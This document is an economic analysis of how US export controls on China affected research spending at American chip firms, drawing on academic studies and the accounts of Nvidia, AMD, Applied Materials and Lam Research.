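The evidence is less reassuring for firms that supplied Chinese companies on the Entity List. The January 2025 draft of *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, the Peking University study that produced the share-price results above, also estimates the effects on research. Liu, Ruan and Zheng used difference-in-differences to compare the American suppliers with other listed American companies. They measured each firm's research spending relative to its size, and how often later patents cited its patents. They also estimated the value of each patent from how the firm's share price moved when the patent office granted it.

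The results below are from the estimates that adjust for differences between firms, such as age, size and debt.

| Outcome | Suppliers of listed Chinese companies | All firms in the suppliers' industries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research spending ratio | No significant change | Down 1.5 percentage points |
| Patent citations | Down | Down |
| Patent value | Down, significant in one of two tests | Down |
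| Sales | −10% | No significant change |
| Employees | −6% | No significant change |

The suppliers' losses of sales and jobs are close to those in the New York Fed study. The suppliers' research ratio averaged about 10 per cent and appeared steady, but the margin of error allows for a change of about one percentage point in either direction.

The fall in patent citations and value may partly reflect the choice of comparison firms. Most American listed companies do little research, and in a typical year the median comparison firm had no patents. The patent data stop in 2023, before the patent office would have granted some of the applications filed in the last few years of the data. Many suppliers first had a customer listed in 2019, shortly before those years. If the missing patents reduce a supplier's citations from 100 to 60, while a comparison firm has no patents to lose, difference-in-differences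 would show a fall of 40 citations even if the supplier was inventing as much as before.

The lower research ratio across whole industries is also hard to attribute to the controls. If losing Chinese customers reduced research, the ratio should have fallen most clearly among the suppliers themselves, but theirs held steady. The industry categories are so broad that the one that includes chips also includes household appliances. The ratio could also have fallen because firms grew faster than their research budgets. Sales and employment in these industries rose in the unadjusted estimates, but the increases were insignificant after adjustment.

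The draft is labelled "Very preliminary", and its abstract does not always match its results. The abstract reports that American suppliers' profits declined, but this is based on a fall in cash flow that is not statistically significant in most estimates. It also reports more patents at the Chinese suppliers of listed companies, while the body of the paper reports fewer. A later conference poster of *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* again reports weaker innovation and finances among 160 American suppliers, but gives no figure for their research spending.

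The peer-reviewed *Export controls and innovation performance* (Anwar, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar result, finding that the Entity List reduced the innovation performance of American suppliers. It matched affected firms with similar unaffected ones, which should make the comparison fairer than one with publicly traded companies in general. However, the three studies of suppliers may rely on many of the same Entity List additions, so they may not be fully independent.

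Only *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation Incentives*, a seminar paper at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school, reports a fall in research spending. American suppliers cut this spending by 20 per cent and filed 19 per cent fewer patents after the US government restricted technology exports to one of their foreign customers.

This cut is more than twice the fall in sales that the New York Fed found, so lost sales alone do not easily explain it. The paper attributes it to weaker protection of the suppliers' intellectual property. A foreign customer that wants more deliveries has a reason to respect its supplier's patents. Once Washington blocks the deliveries, the customer has less to lose by copying the technology, and its government has more reason to allow this. The supplier can then expect to earn less from a new invention. Consistent with this explanation, the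 effects were larger where the supplier and customer had licensed technology to each other or worked together on research.

The affected suppliers also relied more on trade secrets, so the fall in patents probably overstates the fall in invention. But job-market evidence suggests that some research was lost. Suppliers advertised fewer research jobs, and their researchers left at a higher rate. Those who left spent longer between jobs, took pay cuts and moved to less skilled work, so other American laboratories probably did not pick up all the research that the suppliers lost.

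The 20 per cent figure probably does not apply to the largest chip designers, because the effects were weaker at firms that faced strong technological competition from American rivals, as Nvidia does from AMD. The figure also conflicts with *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, which found that suppliers' ratio of research spending to assets held steady. If their assets had not changed, a 20 per cent cut would have lowered that ratio from about 10.4 to 8.3 per cent, well outside the study's margin of error. Until someone explains the difference, 20 per cent is better treated as a high estimate than as the likely effect.

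*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) estimates that American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 per cent in fields that US restrictions covered, relative to other fields. Such applications can fall sharply even if American firms invent as much as before, because a company applies for a Chinese patent to protect an invention in China, often after patenting it at home. If the company no longer expects to sell there, it has less reason to pay for the application.

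### How research can grow and still fall short

The growth in research spending that Schumacher found is compatible with the suppliers' lost sales. Take a supplier with sales of $1,000 million that spends 20 per cent of them on research. Suppose a boom would raise its sales by half, and a control makes them 8.6 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been:

| $ million | Sales | Research spending | Research intensity |
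| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the control | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Boom, no control | 1,500 | 300 | 20% |
| Boom and control, intensity unchanged | 1,371 | 274 | 20% |
| Boom and control, research budget protected | 1,371 | 300 | 21.9% |

In the third row, the supplier spends 37 per cent more on research than before the control, but 8.6 per cent less than it would have spent without the control. Schumacher's unaffected companies raised research spending by 27 per cent after October 2022, so if the supplier were compared with them, the control would seem to have increased its research spending.

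This example takes the fall in sales from the New York Fed study and the unchanged research intensity from *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*. The two studies used different comparison firms, so the suppliers whose sales fell may not be the ones whose intensity held steady. Using the Peking University study's own estimate for sales instead would give a shortfall of about 10 per cent.

A more serious problem is that the study is inconsistent about what its research ratio measures. The text describes it as research divided by sales, but the table of definitions says research divided by total assets. The difference could change the conclusion:

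- If the ratio is to sales, a steady ratio means that research fell in proportion to sales, as in the third row.
- If it is to assets, a steady ratio means that research moved in line with assets. A supplier that lost sales but kept its buildings, machines and cash might not have cut research at all.

The New York Fed found no significant change in suppliers' capital spending, so their assets may well have fallen by less than their sales. A shortfall of 8.6 per cent is therefore possible but not established.

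The third row is most plausible for young or small suppliers. For the large chip companies in Schumacher's sample, the fourth row is at least as likely as the third, since older high-tech firms have usually kept research steady when their cash flow fell.

### Losing access to foreign knowledge

Controls could also weaken research at home without reducing a firm's sales or its research budget. Researchers get knowledge from abroad through joint projects and published papers. If a control or the wider political conflict cuts these links, the same budget may produce fewer inventions. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues found in *Technological Decoupling?* that US sanctions reduced patenting by American firms with Chinese collaborators.

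Esposito (2026), in *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation*, examined how much American invention depends on foreign science. He traced citations from papers funded by the National Science Foundation, the main US government funder of basic research outside medicine, forward to the nearest patent. For example, a patent might cite a paper that in turn cites an NSF-funded one. The gene-editing technology CRISPR took a similar route, beginning with basic research in the United States, developing further in Europe and returning to the United States as a patented technology.

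Esposito found such a path for 360,419 papers. American scientists wrote 83 per cent of the papers at the start of these paths, and American inventors produced about 62 per cent of the patents at the end. But scientists in other countries wrote 56 per cent of the papers in between. The median path had three steps and typically took about eight years from the first paper to the patent application.

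To estimate the effect of isolation, Esposito deleted citations that crossed the US border at random and looked for the next shortest path to a patent:

- **Half of the citations deleted.** The number of paths ending in an American patent fell by 11 per cent. The number ending elsewhere fell by 7 per cent.
- **All of them deleted.** Paths ending in an American patent fell by 16 per cent, and those ending elsewhere by 64 per cent.

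The 16 per cent figure understates the harm of complete isolation, because American scientists would have to do all the intermediate work themselves. Esposito measured their productivity by dividing the number of paths that ended in American patents by the number of American papers along the way. It fell by 9 per cent when he deleted half of the citations and by 50 per cent when he deleted all of them. In artificial intelligence, complete isolation reduced it by more than half.

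The losses were larger for recent papers that have not yet led to a patent. Esposito expects about 61,000 of them to lead to American patents eventually without isolation, and about 39,000 with complete isolation. Many of these papers depend on work now under way abroad, and isolation would keep the results of that work there.

These scenarios differ greatly from export controls on chips. Esposito's deletions affect published science from every country, including American allies, and block it in both directions. The chip rules restrict goods and technology, but US export rules generally exempt published research. An American engineer can still read and cite a Chinese paper about chip design, even if the engineer's employer can't sell a chip to the laboratory that wrote it.

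His mildest scenario, which deleted 10 per cent of cross-border citations, is probably closer to a dispute with one country. It slightly increased the number of paths ending in American patents, because some that would have ended abroad ended in the United States instead. The comparison is still rough, since a dispute with China would remove links only to that country's scientists. The simulation also leaves out how researchers might adapt by finding new collaborators or working on different problems, which could make the losses smaller or larger.

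Citations are also a poor measure of the knowledge that chip controls are most likely to cut off. An engineer who helps a Chinese customer install a new machine may learn why it fails under heavy use, but this may never appear in a paper. If controls stop the sale, the engineer loses that chance to learn. Esposito's simulation therefore leaves out most of what firms learn directly from their customers, and it also exaggerates the loss of published science under the chip rules.

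## AI chip designers: Nvidia and AMD

Nvidia is far larger than the typical firm in those studies, so averages across dozens of suppliers are a poor guide to how the controls affected it. Its accounts show how much Chinese business it stood to lose and how much it spent on research as the controls tightened.

### Nvidia's sales and research spending

Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so fiscal 2026 is roughly the calendar year 2025. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

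| Period | Total sales | Sales to China | China's share | Research spending | Research intensity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fiscal 2022 | 26.9 | 7.1 (old method) | 26% | 5.3 | 19.6% |
| Fiscal 2023 | 27.0 | 5.8 (old method) | 21% | 7.3 | 27.2% |
| Fiscal 2024 | 60.9 | 12.3 | 20% | 8.7 | 14.2% |
| Fiscal 2025 | 130.5 | 25.0 | 19% | 12.9 | 9.9% |
| Fiscal 2026 | 215.9 | 19.7 | 9% | 18.5 | 8.6% |
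| February–April 2026 | 81.6 | 4.6 | 6% | 6.3 | 7.7% |
| May–July 2026 | 96.2 | 7.9 | 8% | 7.1 | 7.3% |
| August–October 2026 | 115.8 | At least 2.4 | – | About 7.7 | About 6.7% |

The first two rows come from Nvidia's annual reports for those years. For the next three, the Chinese sales come from Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note to its annual accounts, and the research spending comes from *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements*. Research spending in the last row is an estimate based on Nvidia's reported operating expenses of $9.2 billion for that quarter and the 84 per cent of operating expenses that went to research in the quarter before.

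In late 2025 Nvidia began classifying sales by where customers are headquartered instead of where they are billed. Under the old method, Chinese sales were $10.3 billion in fiscal 2024 and $17.1 billion in fiscal 2025, well below the figures in the table. The apparent jump from $5.8 billion to $12.3 billion is therefore partly due to the change in accounting.

Nvidia's sales in China doubled between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, although the strict rules of October 2022 and October 2023 were already in force. Nvidia was still selling China chips designed to stay below the thresholds, and demand for them was growing quickly. China's share of Nvidia's sales did not fall sharply until fiscal 2026, after Washington restricted the H20, one of those chips.

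Nvidia's research spending has not closely followed its total sales or its Chinese sales. In fiscal 2023 its total sales were flat and its Chinese sales fell by 19 per cent, yet it raised research spending by 39 per cent. Over the next three years its sales grew eightfold, while its research spending grew only two and a half times. In ITIF's model, a firm always spends the same share of its sales on research, but Nvidia's share has fallen from 27 per cent to about 7 per cent.

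### The H20 in 2025

The H20 is the clearest case of a US rule causing lost sales, because Nvidia was already shipping the chip in large numbers when the US imposed a licence requirement in April 2025. Nvidia estimated the rule's cost in its results for that quarter and its forecast for the next.

| Quarter | H20 sales to China | Sales Nvidia said it lost | Nvidia's research spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
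| February–April 2025 | $4.6 billion | $2.5 billion | $4.0 billion |
| May–July 2025 | None | About $8.0 billion | $4.3 billion |
| August–October 2025 | About $0.05 billion | No estimate | $4.7 billion |

The $8.0 billion was a forecast, and it may be too high. Chinese customers had reason to order early if they expected a ban, so orders in the spring of 2025 could have been higher than normal.

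Nvidia also took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock it could no longer sell and for supplies it had already agreed to buy. The charge was more than it spent on research in the quarter. Adding the charge to the lost sales, for a total of $15 billion, would count the cost of the goods twice. Suppose the written-off goods would have produced all $10.5 billion of the lost sales. Without the rule, Nvidia would have sold goods that cost it $4.5 billion for $10.5 billion, a profit of $6 billion. With the rule, it lost $4.5 billion, so the rule reduced its profit by $10.5 billion.

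Nvidia's research spending rose by 8 per cent in the quarter after April 2025 and by 10 per cent in the one after that. It should have dipped if Nvidia had been funding research from whatever cash was left each quarter. Nvidia's other business grew fast enough to make up for the lost sales, and total sales rose even in the quarter without H20 sales to China. Research spending might have grown faster without the export controls, but Nvidia did not make an emergency cut.

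### Why the H200 licences brought in so little

Washington began to license the H200 in February 2026. By the end of April, Nvidia had earned no revenue from these licences and did not know whether China would let the chips in. In the following quarter, shipments to China of Hopper chips, which include the H200, came to less than 1 per cent of data-centre sales, or under $0.9 billion. They then rose to $2.4 billion before Nvidia stopped shipping. Over nine months, licensed sales brought in less than the H20 had earned in the quarter when Washington restricted it.

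The American terms kept sales low from the start. The licences covered small amounts for named customers. Each chip also had to pass through the United States for inspection, where it incurred a 25 per cent import tariff. Nvidia reported that it could not pass any of the tariff on to customers. But the tariff alone probably did not make the sales unattractive. If the H200 earned Nvidia's average gross margin of 75 per cent, and the tariff applied to the full selling price, Nvidia would still have kept about half the price after production costs and the tariff.

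Chinese government restrictions then kept Nvidia from selling all the chips the US had licensed, according to the company's report for the quarter to July. Nvidia took another charge, of $0.4 billion, for H200 stock and supply commitments.

The halt in November 2026 is harder to explain. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) reported it days after Huang had resigned as chief executive, when Nvidia's Chinese sales were under closer scrutiny. Tao and Chi's *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Nvidia's board had also set up a committee on national security and export controls. Harvey Jones, the board's new chair, spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite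 US Approval* (2026). Political pressure at home is therefore a plausible reason for the halt, but Nvidia has not confirmed it.

### How much of the loss came from Beijing

The two governments' effects are easiest to separate by date.

| Period | Washington | Beijing | Nvidia's sales of the chip to China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April–July 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 and granted none | Encouraged buyers to choose domestic chips | None after the rule |
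| August–October 2025 | Granted some H20 licences | Questioned the H20's security and discouraged purchases | About $0.05 billion |
| February–July 2026 | Licensed small amounts of the H200 | Restricted imports | Under $0.9 billion |
| August–October 2026 | Continued to license the H200 | Let some chips in | $2.4 billion |

The American rule caused almost all of the $10.5 billion loss that Nvidia said it had suffered by July 2025, because Chinese customers had been buying the H20 until the rule took effect. Kress told investors in August that Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20 chips that quarter if geopolitical problems eased, but actual sales were about $50 million. Beijing's discouragement of purchases probably caused most of the shortfall, though late licences and better Chinese competitors may also have contributed. Washington had also complicated sales by asking for 15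 per cent of the revenue without publishing a regulation to codify the arrangement.

Not every sale lost since August 2025 can be attributed to Beijing. Washington allowed China only older or weaker chips, which were easier to refuse than Nvidia's best. Nobody knows whether Beijing would have blocked Blackwell chips if they had been available. The US controls also gave Beijing grounds for acting against Nvidia. In September 2025 China's antitrust regulators issued a preliminary finding that Nvidia had treated Chinese customers unfairly by selling them degraded products designed to comply with the controls. The finding concerned the conditions of China's approval of Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company.

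In its filing for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia said it needed a competitive product that both the American and Chinese governments would approve. Removing the American controls alone would therefore not restore its earlier position. Nvidia noted that an official Chinese plan for data centres endorses new efficiency standards, which Beijing could use to keep Nvidia's chips out. Any resulting loss of sales could be attributed to the American controls only to the extent that they had prompted the standards.

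### From 95 per cent to zero

Huang has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 per cent to zero. The investment research firm Bernstein put it at 66 per cent in 2024. Both can be roughly right, because the 95 per cent figure is from an earlier year. In May 2025 Huang said that the share had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent over the previous four years. If so, the H20 rule removed what was left of a share that was already shrinking.

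Bernstein's figure is an outside estimate of Nvidia's share of all AI chip sales in China, including sales by Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Huang has not published the data behind his figures, which may be based on a narrower definition of the market. Subtracting one source's figure from the other's would therefore be unreliable.

"Zero" applies only to direct sales of AI chips for data centres in China. Nvidia can still sell China many gaming and workstation chips, and it reported $4.6 billion of sales to Chinese customers in the quarter to April 2026, when it shipped no Hopper chips there. It reported $7.9 billion in the next quarter, of which at most $0.9 billion came from Hopper shipments to China. The remaining $7.0 billion is too large to be gaming and workstation chips alone, because Chinese customers would have had to buy almost all of the $7.2 billion that Nvidia sold worldwide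 outside its data-centre business.

A substantial part was therefore probably data-centre equipment. Some may have been networking products, and some may have gone to manufacturers headquartered in China that build servers for customers elsewhere. Nvidia records sales by the customer's headquarters and cautions that the chips may be delivered or used somewhere else. Its reported sales to "China" are therefore not a good measure of how much computing power China receives or of what the controls have cost.

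Market share is also the wrong measure for research funding. Between 2021 and 2024, Nvidia's Chinese revenue grew, but its share fell because the market grew faster. A smaller share of a much larger market can pay for more research. The lost share matters mainly for later sales, if developers who switched to a competitor's chips do not return.

### Whether Nvidia could sell the chips elsewhere

The H20 stock was mostly unsuitable for other customers. In April 2025 Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion, but the actual charge was $4.5 billion, partly because the company reused materials. In the following quarter it sold about $650 million of H20 chips to a customer outside China. These steps recovered some of the cost but replaced only a small fraction of the $10.5 billion in lost sales.

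The H200 charge is more surprising because Nvidia designed the H200 for the world market, not as a reduced version for China, and AI chips were scarce in 2026. Nvidia still had to write down inventory and supply commitments when Chinese demand weakened. By then, customers elsewhere could buy newer Blackwell chips, so the shortage did not guarantee buyers for the H200.

Production capacity is easier to redirect than finished stock. Nvidia said in its report for the quarter to July 2026 that its supply was constrained, and Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* (2026) reported that the company had warned of memory shortages. While such shortages last, Nvidia can replace some of its lost Chinese sales by using the capacity to make other chips.

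But Nvidia is buying much more capacity. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, according to its filings and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Much of the July total was for fiscal 2028 and 2029, so Nvidia could have ordered more for China if it had expected to sell there. Supply was probably short enough in any one quarter for other customers to replace a good part of the lost sales, but losing the Chinese market permanently would still cost Nvidia money.

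### The cost of special versions for China

Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 to comply with successive American rules, but it does not report what the work cost. McKinsey estimates that a new 5-nanometre chip costs $540 million to design. At that price, three new designs would have cost $1.6 billion, or about 6 per cent of Nvidia's research spending from fiscal 2023 to fiscal 2025. Nvidia probably spent far less, because it adapted chips it had already designed.

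The risk of making a product for one country and then losing permission to sell it was a greater expense than design. The H20 charge alone was almost three times that upper limit for design costs. Nvidia warns in its filings that this risk makes investing in any advanced chips less attractive, since new rules may cover a product by the time it is ready. The risk is small for an AI chip with a world market, but it is probably the deciding factor in whether to develop a version that only China would buy.

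The engineers who worked on these versions could have worked on something else. The reduced chips brought in billions of dollars, so the work made commercial sense, but it added little to the technology Nvidia sells elsewhere. Nvidia warns that "deemed export" rules, which treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export, could also burden its engineers. More rules of this kind could delay its research teams regardless of its budget. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not show that any delay has occurred.

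### The research at stake

A simple estimate multiplies the lost sales by research intensity. In the four quarters to July 2026, Nvidia had sales of $303 billion and spent $23.6 billion on research, an intensity of 7.8 per cent. The range of lost Chinese sales is wide because it depends on what China would have bought:

| Sales lost in a year | Assumption | Research at stake | Share of research budget |
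| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10.5 billion | Only the H20 sales that Nvidia said it lost by July 2025 | $0.8 billion | 3% |
| $32 billion | The $8 billion quarterly loss continues for a year | $2.5 billion | 11% |
| $50 billion | Huang's 2025 estimate of what Nvidia could sell China in a year with competitive chips | $3.9 billion | 17% |

The last row is a high estimate for 2025, because it comes from the head of Nvidia, which wants the sales, and leaves out anything the company still sold in China. It could be too low for later years if the Chinese market kept growing. But all three rows are based on the assumptions that Nvidia would have spent the usual share of the extra revenue on research and that it sold none of the chips elsewhere. If it replaced half of the lost sales, the middle estimate would fall to about $1.2 billion.

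Nvidia could afford to cover any of these amounts. In the first nine months of fiscal 2027, it returned $74.2 billion to shareholders through buybacks and dividends, about 20 times the highest estimate of research at stake. In September 2026 the board approved another $150 billion of buybacks. Shareholders are therefore more likely than researchers to have borne the loss.

The make-up of Nvidia's research budget also suggests that money is not the main limit on its research. In the quarter to July 2026, research spending was 64 per cent higher than a year earlier. The cost of computing infrastructure for research rose by 127 per cent, and pay and benefits by 30 per cent. An extra $2.5 billion from China might have paid for more hiring and computing power, but it would more likely have gone to shareholders, given how much cash Nvidia was already returning to them.

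A smaller market could still rule out some projects, most likely products aimed at Chinese buyers. Nvidia's research loss is more likely to be near zero than near the top of the range, at least while the AI boom lasts.

### AMD

AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in AI chips, is smaller and less profitable, and it spends a much larger part of its revenue on research. These figures come from its annual reports:

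| Calendar year | Total sales | Sales to China | China's share | Research spending | Research intensity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | $23.6 billion | $5.2 billion | 22% | $5.0 billion | 21% |
| 2023 | $22.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 15% | $5.9 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | $25.8 billion | $6.2 billion | 24% | $6.5 billion | 25% |

Most of AMD's revenue in these years came from products other than AI chips, including processors for personal computers and game consoles. Its Chinese sales fell in 2023 during a slump in the computer market, so the fall is weak evidence of the controls' effect. AMD nevertheless raised research spending by 17 per cent that year.

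The April 2025 licence rule also covered the MI308, AMD's AI chip for China. AMD took a charge of about $800 million and expected to lose $1.5 billion of sales in 2025. These were large sums for AMD, whose operating profit in 2024 was $1.9 billion. Its sales still grew to $34.6 billion in 2025, and it increased research spending by about a quarter, to $8.1 billion.

At AMD's 2025 research intensity of 23 per cent, $1.5 billion of lost sales would have paid for about $350 million of research, or 4 per cent of its research budget. AMD has less spare profit than Nvidia to cover such a loss, so a modest research loss is more plausible at AMD, though it cannot easily skip research while trying to catch a larger competitor. AMD's accounts show no cut.

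## Makers of chipmaking equipment

Chinese customers accounted for 9 per cent of Nvidia's sales in fiscal 2026. They accounted for 30 per cent at the equipment maker Applied Materials in fiscal 2025, and account for about a third at its competitor Lam Research. If losing Chinese customers reduces research at home, the effect should be easier to see at the two equipment makers than at Nvidia.

Equipment makers may also find it harder to win back a lost customer. A wafer, the silicon disc from which chips are cut, goes through hundreds of steps in a factory, and engineers can spend months or years adjusting a new machine until it produces few faulty chips. Once they have done this with a Chinese machine, they would have to repeat much of the work to return to an American one. The American firm also loses years of income from spare parts, repairs and upgrades. In the quarter to June 2026, Lam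 Research (2026) earned 37 per cent of its revenue from customer support, a category that also includes some older types of machine.

Some of the lost business is research. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen's study for CSIS, reports that equipment makers trained their Chinese customers, helped them plan factories and, before October 2022, sometimes did contract research on advanced manufacturing for them.

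### Sales and research spending

Applied Materials' financial year ends in late October. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Period | Total sales | Sales to China | China's share | Research spending | Research intensity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fiscal 2021 | 23.1 | 7.5 | 33% | 2.5 | 10.8% |
| Fiscal 2022 | 25.8 | 7.3 | 28% | 2.8 | 10.7% |
| Fiscal 2023 | 26.5 | 7.2 | 27% | 3.1 | 11.7% |
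| Fiscal 2024 | 27.2 | 10.1 | 37% | 3.2 | 11.9% |
| Fiscal 2025 | 28.4 | 8.5 | 30% | 3.6 | 12.6% |
| November 2025–July 2026 | 24.0 | – | 28% (last quarter) | 3.1 | 12.7% |

Applied Materials increased its research spending every year, whether its sales in China rose or fell. The smallest increase, 4 per cent, came in fiscal 2024, when sales in China were at their highest. The next year, those sales fell by $1.6 billion and the company raised research spending by 10 per cent (Applied Materials, 2025). Its sales in Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its factories, grew by $2.8 billion.

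The company could probably have maintained its research spending even if full decoupling had ended all its Chinese sales in fiscal 2025. ITIF's model would predict a 30 per cent cut in that spending, or about $1.1 billion. At the company's average gross margin of 48.7 per cent, its Chinese sales brought in about $4.2 billion of gross profit. Its operating profit was $8.3 billion, so it could have left research unchanged and still kept about half of that profit. It would have had to reduce its payments to shareholders, which came to $6.3 billion that year.

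In late 2025, the companies forecast much smaller losses. Particle.news' *Applied Materials Beats Q4, Lifts Outlook as China Curbs Darken 2026* reports that Applied Materials expected wider controls to cost it about $600 million of revenue in fiscal 2026. Lam expected to lose the same amount in 2026, according to the investment research firm Zacks. Based on the share of revenue each company spends on research, $600 million would fund $60 million to $80 million of research, or 2 to 3 per cent of its annual research budget. The actual loss may have been smaller if the forecasts included the rule on affiliates of listed firms, which BIS suspended in November 2025. But the forecasts leave out sales the companies had already lost to earlier rules.

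Lam's recent quarters show that China's share of sales can be an unreliable measure of the damage. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Quarter ending | Total sales | China's share | Sales to China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | About 5.3 | 43% | 2.3 |
| December 2025 | About 5.3 | 35% | About 1.9 |
| March 2026 | 5.8 | 34% | About 2.0 |
| June 2026 | 6.7 | 26% | About 1.7 |
| September 2026 | 8.2 | 35% | 2.9 |

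Lam's Chinese sales were 27 per cent higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, but China's share of its total sales was eight percentage points lower because sales elsewhere had grown faster. Growth elsewhere also reduced China's share of Applied Materials' sales, from 35 to 28 per cent in the year to July 2026, while its Chinese sales barely changed (Applied Materials, 2026).

In its filing for the September quarter, Lam said that licence requirements had reduced its Chinese revenue and might reduce it further, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026). This is compatible with rising sales, which might have risen more without the controls. Lam's research spending does not show an obvious loss. It grew by 13 per cent to $2.4 billion in the year to June 2026, while total sales grew by 26 per cent.

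KLA, the third large American equipment maker, and ASML in the Netherlands also depend on Chinese buyers. ASML made 29.1 per cent of its sales in China in 2025, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. ASML expects about 20 per cent in 2026.

### Stockpiling before the rules tightened

Chinese chipmakers have a reason to buy a machine early when they expect it to become unavailable. From 2022 the US government said it would update its controls every year, which gave chipmakers time to prepare. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch equipment maker, told investors that Chinese purchases would probably fall soon because customers were struggling to absorb what they had already bought. CSIS takes this to mean that many machines were still waiting to be installed. A Lam executive also described "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers.

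Suppose a Chinese chipmaker would buy 10 machines a year without export controls. At the end of year 1, the US government restricts exports of some machines, and the chipmaker expects much stricter rules by year 4.

| Year | Purchases without controls | Purchases with controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 3 |

From year 2 to year 5 the factory buys 36 machines instead of 40, so the controls reduce its purchases by 10 per cent. But comparing year 1 with year 2 suggests that the controls raised purchases by 50 per cent, and comparing year 3 with year 5 suggests a cut of 77 per cent. Difference-in-differences does not correct these errors if buyers in the comparison group have no reason to stockpile.

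Real accounts can mislead in the same way. Applied Materials' Chinese sales in the quarter to October, the last month of its financial year, changed as follows:

- **2021 to 2022:** down 35 per cent, from $2.06 billion to $1.34 billion. The October 2022 rules were in force for the last three weeks.
- **2022 to 2023:** up 122 per cent, to $2.96 billion.
- **2021 to 2025:** down 5 per cent, to $1.96 billion.

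Each comparison could support a different view of the controls. Combining full years does not help much either, because sales to China were 17 per cent higher in fiscal 2023 and 2024 together than in the previous two years.

Stockpiling explains only part of the increase. China was also building many factories for older types of chip, which the controls mostly did not restrict. China's share rose to 44 per cent in the quarter to October 2023 partly because other customers were buying less. Sales to Taiwan fell by more than half over the same year, according to Applied Materials.

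The early orders came at a useful time for research at home. In fiscal 2024 Applied Materials' sales outside China fell by 11 per cent, but its Chinese sales rose by $2.9 billion. Without that increase, total sales would have fallen by 8 per cent instead of rising by 2 per cent. The controls may therefore have helped to bring in money for research during a slump by moving sales forward from later years. The AI boom arrived before the company had to manage without those orders.

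According to figures Allen took from company reports, the combined Chinese sales of the three large American equipment makers grew faster than their sales elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. This was not true every year for Applied Materials, one of the three. The company reported that its Chinese sales fell by 4 per cent in fiscal 2022 while its sales elsewhere rose by 19 per cent, and its Chinese sales lagged again in fiscal 2023.

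According to its accounts, Applied Materials' research spending grew by 21 per cent from roughly the two years before the October 2022 rules to the two years after. Schumacher found average increases of 68 per cent for affected chip companies and 27 per cent for unaffected ones. Applied Materials had much more to lose in China than Nvidia, and its research spending did not rise as sharply as the average for affected firms. One company's results cannot show that the rules slowed research.

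### China's plans before the controls

American firms would have faced Chinese competition even without export controls. Allen's main argument is that China's drive for self-sufficiency in chipmaking equipment began before the controls. A 2006 plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology. In September 2015, more than two years before the US cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, Beijing published targets for Chinese suppliers to provide half of the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre chips before 2020 and 30 per cent of the equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre chips before 2025.

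State funding for Chinese equipment makers followed the targets. A state investment fund bought into AMEC, which makes etching machines, in 2015. Naura, which makes several types of chip equipment, received $1.3 billion of state support in 2021. Allen counts the Naura funding as support that came before the controls, but it came after the Huawei and SMIC listings, so only the AMEC investment clearly supports his argument.

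CSIS also collected the research spending of the eight largest listed Chinese equipment makers. Spending grew very quickly from 2015, but the growth rate fell somewhat after 2021. If the October 2022 rules had set off a boom, growth should have sped up. Allen suggests that the stricter rules may have slowed growth by making it harder to get foreign parts and expertise, and that stockpiling foreign machines may have reduced demand for Chinese ones. A third possibility is that fast growth is harder to maintain as companies get larger. The figures also leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries and Shanghai Microelectronics Equipment (SMEE), a maker of lithography machines, so a shift of research to those companies would look like a slowdown.

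Allen does not deny that the controls made China more determined. After the ZTE case, Beijing told local governments to do all they could for the chip industry. In 2019 Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese memory maker, and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people full time to removing American technology from YMTC's production. YMTC was preparing for US controls, though no significant one applied to it at the time.

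YMTC's decision qualifies Allen's argument. The government's aims may have been fixed, but chipmakers still chose which machines to buy, and those that trusted their American suppliers had little commercial reason to risk buying from local ones until controls became a threat. Because of China's earlier ambitions, American firms would have lost some business even without the controls, but not necessarily as much or as soon.

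### Chinese suppliers' share of local purchases

By CSIS's count, Chinese firms supplied 9.6 per cent of the equipment bought by customers in China in 2023 and 3.2 per cent of the equipment sold worldwide. Bernstein put the domestic share at 15 per cent. Almost all of these machines were for making older types of chip.

More recent figures from the R Street Institute are much higher. They put the domestic share at 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025, ahead of Beijing's targets. The share is above 40 per cent for etching and thin-film deposition, which are Lam Research's main businesses and an important part of Applied Materials' business. By 2025 Naura had risen to fifth place among the world's equipment makers, and the number of Chinese firms in the top 20 had grown from one in 2022 to four.

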